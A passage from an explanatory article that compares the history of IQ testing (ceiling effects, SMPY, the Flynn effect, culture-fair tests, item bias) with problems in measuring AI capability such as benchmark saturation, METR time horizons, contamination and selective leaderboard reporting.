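or 1.7 percentage points. Someone who would get 98% right can therefore easily score lower than the first person. A tester would need about 1,950 questions to separate the two by twice the typical error of the difference, or fewer if both answered the same ones. Even a perfect score isn't conclusive, because the 97% person gets 100 out of 100 about one time in 20.

### Hollingworth's children and IQs above 160

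The highest possible IQ on the 1916 Stanford-Binet fell as children got older. A person who passed every test had a mental age of 19 and a half, which meant an IQ of 195 at age ten, 150 at thirteen and 122 for an adult, whose age Terman counted as 16. A child who scored 180 at eight could not score that high after the age of 10 years and 10 months.

Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, spent 23 years looking for children in and around the city who scored 180 or more on this test. She found 12. *Children Above 180 IQ*, published in 1942 after her death, describes how some of them were bored at school and had trouble making friends. She thought children with IQs between about 125 and 155 had an easier time. Twelve children who happened to come to her attention can't show how common such troubles are, but she had noticed that the label "gifted" covered children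 with very different needs.

The IQs are doubtful. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a score of 180 should occur about once in 20 million people, so finding 12 near one city would be very unlikely. Hollingworth used the old quotients, which were very high more often than the bell curve implies.

Deviation IQs rank people within an age group, so they become unreliable at high scores that few people in the norm group reach. A norm group of 2,000 should include about three people above 145, and has only about a one in 16 chance of including anyone above 160. Most publishers stop at 160, but in 2008 Pearson issued extended norms for one of its children's scales that went up to 210. Above 160, a publisher is mostly extrapolating from a curve, much as Tracking AI does for chatbots.

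### The SAT at age 12

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, used a harder test instead of extending the scale of an easier one. In 1969 he gave the SAT to a 13-year-old who had been studying computer science at the university, and the boy did so well that Johns Hopkins admitted him that autumn. Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. At its first talent search, in March 1972, 396 pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14, took the mathematics section of the SAT.

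Psychologists call it out-of-level testing when pupils take a test meant for older students. Exceptionally able pupils bunched near the maximum on tests for their own grade, but they spread out on the SAT, which is meant for 17-year-olds and runs from 200 to 800. A mathematics score of 390 before the age of 13 put a pupil in roughly the top 1% of the age group, and a score of 700 in roughly the top one in 10,000.

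The researchers then followed them for decades:

| Group, selected at about 12 or 13 | People | Age at follow-up | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in mathematics | 1,975 | early thirties | About a quarter had doctorates |
| Top 1% in mathematics, two groups from the 1970s | 1,650 | about 50 | 4.1% had tenure at a major research university; together they held 681 patents |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning | 320 | 38 | 44% had doctorates |
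| The same level, from a separate search run by Duke University | 259 | 40 | 37% had doctorates; 9% held patents |

About 2% of American adults have a doctorate, so all these rates are high. The gap between a quarter and 44% suggests that differences within the top 1% matter, but the two groups grew up at different times and the second was older when the researchers counted its doctorates.

Comparisons within one group are better evidence. Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found in 2005 that, among the 1,975 people, higher scores at 13 were associated with more doctorates, more patents and higher incomes 20 years later. A degree might give people the same opportunities whatever their ability, so Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people with the same highest degree. In their 2008 study of 1,586 people, those with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to hold a patent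 or to have published scientific work.

We can't tell from these results how much of the success was due to ability. The children entered a talent search because a school or parent put them forward, and most came from well-educated families. A family that pays for a mathematics tutor may raise both a child's SAT score and the child's chance of earning a doctorate. Stanley's staff also helped high scorers skip grades and take college courses, so the scores affected some of the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The Duke results make it less likely that the success was due entirely to Stanley's programme, but Duke's pupils had volunteered too.

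It is also unclear what an adult test measures in a child. For a 17-year-old, an algebra question partly tests memory of lessons. Stanley argued that a 12-year-old who hasn't had the lessons must reason the answer out, which would make the SAT a purer test of reasoning at that age. But a 12-year-old who has learned algebra at home may get the same score by remembering it.

In 1983 Benbow and Stanley reported 13 boys for every girl among those who scored at least 700 in mathematics before age 13. They had earlier suggested that biology might partly explain boys' lead. By the 1990s the ratio in Duke's talent search was about four to one. Biology doesn't change that fast, so differences in teaching, encouragement or who entered the search must have accounted for much of the earlier gap.

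### Linking tests and choosing questions

To compare a child who took the easy test with one who took the hard test, testers have to put both tests on one scale. This is called linking, and it needs something in common, either questions that appear on both tests or people who took both. Testers usually rely on item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In the simplest version,

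chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose that an easy and a hard test share ten questions, and that statisticians first set the average difficulty of each test to 0. The shared questions come out at 2 on the easy test's scale and −1 on the hard test's. They are the same questions, so the scales must be 3 units apart, and the statisticians add 3 to every figure from the hard test. Now take two pupils with abilities of 3.5 and 4.5 on the common scale, and give them 100 questions of average difficulty for each test:

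| | Weaker pupil | Stronger pupil | Gap divided by its typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 97% | 99% | 0.9 |
| Hard test | 62% | 82% | 3.1 |

The pupils differ by the same amount in both rows, but only the hard test can show the difference. This all assumes that the two tests measure the same ability. If the easy test is mostly arithmetic and the hard one mostly geometry, the calculation still produces a common scale, but that scale doesn't mean much.

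In adaptive testing, a computer raises or lowers the difficulty after each answer. A question gives the most information when the person has an even chance of getting it right. The usual measure of this information is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. By that measure, one question with even odds gives more information than eight that the person would get right 97% of the time. Binet's examiners adjusted the difficulty in a similar way when they moved up the age levels until the child failed. But the method only works if there are questions that are hard enough.

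### FrontierMath

AI evaluators call the ceiling effect saturation. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, was supposed to delay it for a long time. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When Tier 4, the most difficult part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

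The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. Even if all 19 had been impossible to get right at launch, the launch score would have been only about 8% on the other 31, so the corrections explain little of the rise. But they show that errors in an answer key can cap scores well below 100%, however capable the model is.

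OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, which suggests that the model had not learned the answers.

Version 2 has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's figures for other models, including 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, or 36 problems. If Astra solved everything Fable did, the two models differed on only four problems. Even if they were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four. Astra may well be much better at mathematics than Fable, but this test no longer has enough hard problems to show it.

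### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is to link benchmarks through shared test-takers. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and works out how hard each one is from models that took several. It can thus compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as models in between connect them. The formula that Epoch AI uses is close to the one above:

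expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's slope measures how sharply it separates models near its own difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values are relative to those two. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range give little information about a model's ability.

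In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. By the formula, they would score 98.7% and 98.0% on ARC-AGI, but 55% and 45% on an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 165.

The index doesn't show how big a two-point lead is in any other sense. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, whose points aren't equal steps in intelligence either. A single number also hides differences between subjects. On Epoch AI's separate scale for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164. Including people on the same scale makes this problem worse, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models. To address this, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one.

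### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, changed the unit. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. For most tasks it pays professionals to work against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It then fits a curve for each AI system, which can be written as

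chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time and β expresses how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. This is item response theory again, except that a clock fixes the difficulty of each task.

People often misread a two-hour horizon. The two hours refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, and the system's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the professionals it timed to new hires, because they don't know the project. Someone familiar with it would be faster.

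Hours are easier to understand than index points, but they don't remove the ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more and none takes more than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out early in 2026, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

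With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on choices that shouldn't matter much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 9 if it is treated as never having failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that would be a better performance than its real one. The horizon drops because the curve can then fall more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that this drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

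Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also point out that 29% of the tasks had no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's figure instead.

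The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is wrong but the doubling time is unaffected.

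In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One reason is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

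The other difficulty is that much important work has no answer key. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are far from saturated, but their scores depend on human judgment, which is slow and open to dispute.

### Testing without an older group

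Stanley could borrow a test designed for older students. Large numbers of 17-year-olds had taken the SAT, and colleges knew roughly what a score of 700 meant. The strongest AI systems have no more capable AI systems to be compared with. People still do better at some tasks that call for judgment, but GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems that expert mathematicians wrote, and giving that test to more people wouldn't raise its ceiling.

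Evaluators can still set problems that no person has solved, if someone can check the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. It gets one attempt and at most $300 of computing per problem. Evaluators don't need to know the answers beforehand, and a model can't have memorised solutions that didn't exist.

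GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. This is the opposite problem, a floor effect, like the zeros on Army Alpha. A model that could solve 3% of such problems would still solve none of these 68 about one time in eight, so the test can't rank the other four models or show that Astra is better than them. The test also measures skill at writing proofs in Lean, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it.

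Stanley's successors could also wait 25 years to see whether children who scored higher at 13 achieved more as adults. Developers replace a leading AI model within months, so evaluators need outcomes they can observe quickly, such as whether clients would accept the model's work on paid projects.

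## Rising scores and the Flynn effect

Every few decades, publishers replace the norm group behind a deviation IQ by testing a new sample and setting its average to 100, which psychologists call renorming. For much of the twentieth century, this hid a large rise in performance, since each new sample did better on the same questions than the one before but was still assigned an average of 100.

### How Flynn found the rise

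James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed the rise in scores by accident in the early 1980s. He explains in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that he was looking through IQ test manuals to see how well the tests correlated with American military tests. The manuals didn't include those correlations, but each one reported how a group of people had done on both the new edition and an older one. In every case the group had scored higher on the older test. Children who averaged 100 on Wechsler's children's scale with norms from 1972, for example, averaged 108 on the version with norms from 1947–48.

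The same children took both tests, so the 8-point difference had to come from the norm groups. An average performance in 1972 would have been well above average 25 years earlier.

A journal editor found this evidence too fragmentary, so Flynn collected every study he could find in which the same people had taken two or more of these tests. In 1984 he reported results from 73 studies with about 7,500 participants. White Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year.

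Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist, suggested several reasons the rise in scores could be misleading. The samples might be unrepresentative, the questions had changed between editions, and children might be reaching their adult level sooner. Flynn then looked for countries that gave nearly all their young men the same test before military service. His 1987 study of 14 nations found gains of 5 to 25 points in one generation. The largest gains were on matrix puzzles, where both men had expected almost none.

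In 2015, the psychologists Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Average scores had risen by 30 points over the century, according to HumanProgress' *IQ scores rising massively*. The rise was faster in some decades than in others, and it has recently slowed or reversed in several countries.

### Declines in Norway and the United States

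Norway has given conscripts the same test since 1954. Average scores rose until about 1993 and then fell. Some researchers blamed the fall on less able parents having more children, while others blamed immigration. Both explanations concern which families the conscripts come from, so neither predicts a difference between brothers.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers among Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 and found the rise, turning point and fall in scores within families too. Some men had no score on record, and after the researchers corrected for this, the decline was larger than the raw averages suggested. The trends within and between families then matched, as TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* explains. This is strong evidence that something in the men's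 surroundings changed, but it doesn't identify what.

The American evidence is weaker. In 2023, Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon reported on 394,378 adults who answered questions on a research website between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrix puzzles and on number and letter series, changed little on verbal reasoning, and rose on a test of rotating three-dimensional shapes. But the participants were volunteers, and the website may have attracted a different kind of visitor in 2018 than in 2006. The researchers compared people of the same age, sex and education, which only partly corrects for this.

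### Proposed causes

More schooling could account for a good part of the rise in scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Children in rich countries now stay at school several years longer than their great-grandparents did. However, Flynn found that the gains were smallest on the subtests closest to school lessons, such as arithmetic and general knowledge. If schooling is responsible, it must have worked mainly by teaching children how to approach unfamiliar problems.

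The British psychologist Richard Lynn credited better nutrition with at least 15 points over 50 years. People also grew taller in that period, which makes the idea plausible. But Dutch men whose mothers were pregnant during the famine of 1944–45 did no worse than others on their military tests. A few months of hunger before birth may matter less than a poor diet throughout childhood, so the famine doesn't rule out nutrition. Nutrition can't easily explain the Norwegian decline, though, since Norwegians were not eating worse in the 1990s.

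People have also become more used to tests. The zeros on Army Alpha show how much unfamiliarity can lower scores, and small test-taking habits can add up. Someone who guesses on ten five-option questions instead of leaving them blank will get two more right on average. Flynn thought test familiarity could not explain gains this large.

He put more weight on a change in how people think. In one Wechsler subtest, people say what two things have in common, and scores on it rose by perhaps 20 points per generation. A farmer in 1900, asked about a dog and a rabbit, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. The farmer knew this, or could have learned it in a minute, but had little reason to think the category was what mattered. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* supports this kind of explanation. It found that researchers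 can use the kind of thinking each item requires to predict which items within a single test will show the largest gains.

### Whether ability rose as much as scores

Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. White Americans gained almost 25 IQ points between 1918 and 1995, so the average man of the First World War would score about 75 on the later norms. Jensen had written that a person with an IQ of 75 may be a keen baseball fan and still not know how many players are on a team. Flynn asked whether almost half of white Americans in 1918 had been unable to understand baseball.

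Researchers can examine this statistically by testing for measurement invariance. In the formula from the first section, an answer equals a constant plus a loading times the attribute, plus noise. If only the attribute has changed, every subtest score should rise in proportion to its loading. If one subtest score rises more than that, its constant has changed as well, and people with the same level of the attribute now score higher on that subtest than before.

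Suppose that reasoning ability rose by 5 points between two generations, and that two subtests both have a loading of 0.8:

| Subtest | Expected rise | Observed rise | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Similarities | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The average score rose by 8 points. On one reading, half of that rise came from something specific to the similarities subtest. Alternatively, ability may have risen by 15 points, which would explain the full 12-point rise on similarities, while arithmetic scores lagged because people started using calculators. A researcher needs more subtests or outside knowledge to choose between these readings.

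Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this method to five sets of data. Three were Dutch, including results on Wechsler's adult scale from 1967 and 1999, and the other two came from earlier studies in Estonia and Denmark. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable", because scores on some subtests had shifted by more or less than changes in the underlying abilities could explain. A rise in the abilities the tests were designed to measure therefore can't explain the whole rise in scores, though it may explain part of it.

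The Norwegian data support the same conclusion. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that matrix puzzles accounted for most of the rise up to 1993, and that the later fall came from the word and number tests. Neither the rise nor the fall reflected a change in general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two likely reasons for the fall: some words on the test had become old-fashioned, and young men had come to rely on digital tools for calculation. Keeping the questions unchanged for 70 years made the scores easy to compare, but a word that was ordinary in 1954 might be obscure by 2000.

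Measurement invariance sometimes holds. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall in reasoning with figures among German students that did meet the condition, which makes the fall harder to dismiss as a quirk of the test.

Something real may have improved even when invariance fails. Someone who habitually sorts things into categories may be better at biology or computer programming, even if the habit isn't what Wechsler had in mind. As Graham (2001) points out, the Flynn effect makes it difficult to compare generations but is weak evidence about how well a test works within one generation.

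### Aged norms and the death penalty

Old norms inflate a person's IQ score by about 0.3 points a year, so a man who scores 74 on a test with 20-year-old norms would score about 68 on new ones. In an American murder case, this difference can decide whether he may be executed, because the law bars executing people with intellectual disability, and a score of about 70 or below is usually part of that diagnosis.

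In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional. It left the states to decide who qualifies, and many required an IQ of 70 or below, along with serious difficulties in daily life that began in childhood. Florida refused to hear any other evidence if a prisoner scored above 70. The court struck down that rule in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), writing that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), states must now treat a score as a range that allows for the test's error. If the range reaches 70, they must also consider how the person copes with daily life.

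Joseph Smith, convicted of a murder in Alabama in 1997, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal court called it a close case, looked at his schooling and daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide how judges should combine several scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without deciding, which left the lower court's ruling in place, so Alabama cannot execute him. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reports that the vote was five to four.

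Dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts could combine several scores into a composite, which is often more precise than any single score, or use the median as a reasonable estimate. He thought it made no sense to rely on the bottom of the range for the lowest score. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that experts have not agreed on a single method, and that none of the experts in Smith's case had used either of Alito's methods.

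Alito was right that combining scores reduces random error. Smith's five scores average 74.6. If each has a typical error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 3/√5, or about 1.3, and the range within two such errors of the average is about 72 to 77. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every score in the same direction. If the norms had been ten years old on average, the average score would be about 3 points too high, and the corrected range would be about 69 to 74, which includes the cut-off.

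American courts disagree about correcting for old norms. In 2005 a federal appeals court told a judge in Virginia to consider the Flynn effect, while Kentucky's highest court refused to allow for it. The argument for a correction is that the legal question is how a person compares with people today, not with people 20 years ago. The argument against it is that the usual correction, 0.3 points a year, is an average over many people and tests, and nobody knows whether it is right for one defendant. It may also be too large for someone tested recently. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* examines the latest American adult test, on which the gain since the previous edition was much smaller than three points a decade. Giving the person a test with new norms avoids most of the problem, but the law also requires evidence that the disability began in childhood, and a court can't replace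 a test someone took at school 40 years ago.

### Why benchmark scores rise

Scores on AI benchmarks have risen much faster than IQ scores, and there are at least four possible reasons. The models may be more capable, they may have seen the questions in training, their developers may have trained them for that type of question, or companies may publish only their best results.

Flynn compared the same people's scores on an old test and a new one. Researchers can check for contamination in a similar way, by giving the same models old questions and fresh ones of equal difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the well-known GSM8K set in difficulty and number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems.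 Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. But the leading models of the time dropped very little, and even models that had memorised some old problems could solve many new ones.

School mathematics contests have new questions every year. For *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on contests as soon as the questions came out. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, using human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 version than their 2025 results would predict, and one did nearly 60 points better. Contamination had inflated the 2024 scores, but the best models still got about 90% on the 2025 questions, which did not exist when developers trained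 them.

Testing models on new questions doesn't reveal whether they were trained towards the test's format, because the new questions have the same format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) found that newer models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even when both were trained with the same amount of compute. When the researchers gave all the models the same extra practice on similar questions, most of the newer models' lead disappeared. This resembles a failure of measurement invariance. An old and a new model with the same underlying ability got different scores because one had practised more.

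Selective reporting is a separate problem. The best-known study of it, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examines Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level by luck alone. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the site. Its win rate on similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score did not improve. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and the site's operators disputed parts of the study. The effect of luck is simple arithmetic, however, and votes cast after a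 model's release would gradually correct the inflated score.

These distortions are large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard, but too small to explain the overall rise in scores. At least in mathematics, much of the progress must be real. In 14 months, models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, and memorisation can't account for GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open conjectures.

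It is harder to tell how far the improvement extends to other work, much as Flynn couldn't tell what else had changed when people got better at puzzles. But AI evaluators who have kept a copy of a 2023 model can give it the same practice and the same new questions as a 2026 model, whereas nobody could give a modern test to the children of 1932.

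## The search for culture-free and culture-fair tests

Psychologists developed matrix puzzles, on which Flynn found the largest gains, while looking for test questions that people could solve without a particular language or education. A vocabulary question is a poor measure of reasoning if one child grew up hearing the word and another didn't. Army Beta had already dropped written questions, but its pictures still showed things that many people had never seen.

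Otto Klineberg, a psychologist at Columbia University, tried some of those pictures on children at the Yakima reservation in Washington State. *An Experimental Study of Speed and Other Factors in "Racial" Differences* (Klineberg, 1928) reports that most of the children didn't notice the missing net on the tennis court or the missing filament in the light bulb. It also mentions an Italian child who was shown a house without a chimney and added a crucifix, because every house he knew had a crucifix. Another test asked which two things a crowd always has: closeness, danger, dust, excitement or number. Pupils at Native American schools in Nebraska and South Dakota often chose danger and dust, which is reasonable if the crowds they had seen were on a prairie.

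Klineberg mainly studied speed. He gave Yakima and white children hands-on puzzles, such as fitting pieces into a board. The Yakima children took longer but made fewer mistakes, so how able they looked compared with the white children depended on whether the examiner scored time or errors. Black children in New York worked faster than Black children in West Virginia, which suggests that pace depends on surroundings, although quicker families may have been more likely to move to the city.

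The evidence on language was harder to interpret. Florence Goodenough found that, across nine groups, speaking a foreign language at home had a correlation of −0.75 with IQ, but she thought the less able groups had been slower to learn English. Klineberg replied that some groups keep their language because they are attached to it. Goodenough's own test, in which children draw a person, ranked the groups much as verbal tests did. She first took this as evidence of real differences in ability. By 1950 she had changed her mind, and she and Dale Harris called the search for a culture-free test "illusory".

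### Raven, Cattell and the Davis-Eells Games

The British psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. He had been testing families for a study of the causes of intellectual disability, and needed something he could use with people of any age and education. The test has 60 designs, each with a piece missing. One of the harder kind might look like this:

| Left | Middle | Right |
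|---|---|---|
| Circle with 1 dot | Square with 2 dots | Triangle with 3 dots |
| Square with 1 dot | Triangle with 2 dots | Circle with 3 dots |
| Triangle with 1 dot | Circle with 2 dots | ? |

The number of dots rises by one from left to right, and every row has one circle, one square and one triangle, so the answer is a square with three dots. Someone who noticed only the dots might choose a circle with three dots.

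People can solve the puzzle without words, but they need to be used to reading a grid in rows and to expect a rule to connect the figures. In 2009 Symen Brouwers and colleagues combined results from 798 samples in 45 countries and found higher scores among people with more education and in countries with more developed school systems. Those countries are also richer and healthier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of schooling. The effect of practice is clearer because researchers can test it with experiments. When Patrick Loesche and colleagues taught people the rules behind the puzzles before the test, those people solved more puzzles.

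Raymond Cattell, no relation to James McKeen Cattell, combined matrices with other puzzles in his culture-free test of 1940. In one type of puzzle, a dot lies inside a circle but outside a square, and the person has to find another drawing where a dot could go in the same position. By about 1960 the test had been renamed "culture-fair", which was a more modest claim. A culture-free test would require nothing that people learn, while a culture-fair test can require learned things if they are equally familiar to the groups being compared. A test could be fair for comparing people in Paris and Chicago but unfair for comparing people in Chicago and a village without a school. Even within the United States, Cattell's test didn't reliably close the gaps between groups' scores. In a 1968 study by Louise Willard, poor Black children did about as badly on it as on the Stanford-Binet.

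Kenneth Eells and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied several thousand pupils in one Midwestern city to find the test questions on which rich and poor children differed most. In one question, pupils had to complete "symphony is to composer as book is to", and 81% of those from well-off homes chose "author", compared with 51% of those from poor homes. The Davis-Eells Games, which Eells and Allison Davis, also at Chicago, published in 1953, replaced such questions with cartoons of everyday problems. The examiner read everything aloud, and pupils did not have to hurry.

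The design of the Davis-Eells Games was reasonable, but other researchers soon found that poor children scored about as far behind on the Games as on ordinary tests, and that the scores predicted schoolwork less well. Davis and Eells could answer that schools rewarded the wrong things. But the test was of little use to a head teacher who wanted to know which pupils would need help, and schools stopped using it.

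### Score gaps, biased predictions and biased items

People who call a test biased may mean that one group has a lower average score, that scores are poor predictors of how that group's members will do later, or that some questions are unfair to them. A test can have any of these problems without the others.

Suppose a college predicts grades with the formula 40 + 0.3 × test score. One group averages 100 on the test and 70 in grades, and another averages 90 and 67. The formula predicts both grade averages exactly, so it is unbiased even though the groups' average test scores differ. If the lower-scoring group actually averaged 70 in grades, the formula would underpredict its grades by three points, and the college would reject some people who would have done as well as those it admitted. The usual check, which Anne Cleary set out in 1968, is to fit the formula separately in each group and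 see whether the lines differ.

To find biased items, statisticians look for differential item functioning. They compare people from two groups who have the same overall score, and ask whether one group still does better on a particular question. This is measurement invariance again, checked one question at a time. Here are invented figures for the question about crowds:

| Score on the whole test | City pupils correct | Prairie pupils correct | Ratio of the odds |
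|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Middle | 60% | 43% | 2.0 |
| High | 80% | 67% | 2.0 |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so 40% means odds of 0.67 and 25% means odds of 0.33. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a common method, statisticians average the ratio of the two groups' odds over all the score levels. A result of 1 means the question works the same way in both groups. The Educational Testing Service, which produces many American tests, treats a ratio above about 1.9 as large if it is also statistically reliable.

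Statistics identify biased questions better than intuition does. One question on Wechsler's children's scale asked what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight with you, and critics often cited it as unfair to Black children. In 1979 Frank Miele found that it was easy for them compared with the other questions. But the statistical method uses the test itself to decide who is equally able, so it can't detect bias that puts a group at the same disadvantage on every question.

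Defenders of the familiar tests rely mostly on how well the tests predict later performance. Cleary found that the SAT predicted Black and white students' grades about equally well at two colleges and overestimated Black students' grades at a third. Later American studies of admission and employment tests have often found the same overestimation. Measurement error causes some of this. A high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of someone's true ability lies closer to their group's average than the score does. A single prediction formula for everyone will therefore overestimate the performance of the group with the lower average, even if every question is fair.

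The counter-argument is that the outcome a test predicts may share the test's bias. If a school both tests and teaches in English, a child who speaks little English will get a low score and then low grades. The prediction is correct, but it doesn't show that the child reasons badly. A supervisor's prejudice could likewise lower the ratings that an employment test is supposed to predict. This is a good reason not to treat accurate prediction as evidence of innate ability, but a weaker reason to stop using a test for prediction, unless the school or employer can also change what it rewards. Under American law, an employer may also have to justify a test that one group passes less often.

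### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test for machines on which earlier training would not help. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as keeping only the largest shape, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume "core knowledge", a few concepts that developmental psychologists think children have very early, such as that objects hold together and that some things act with a purpose. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest version excludes letters, numbers, recognisable drawings, and conventions such as green for "go".

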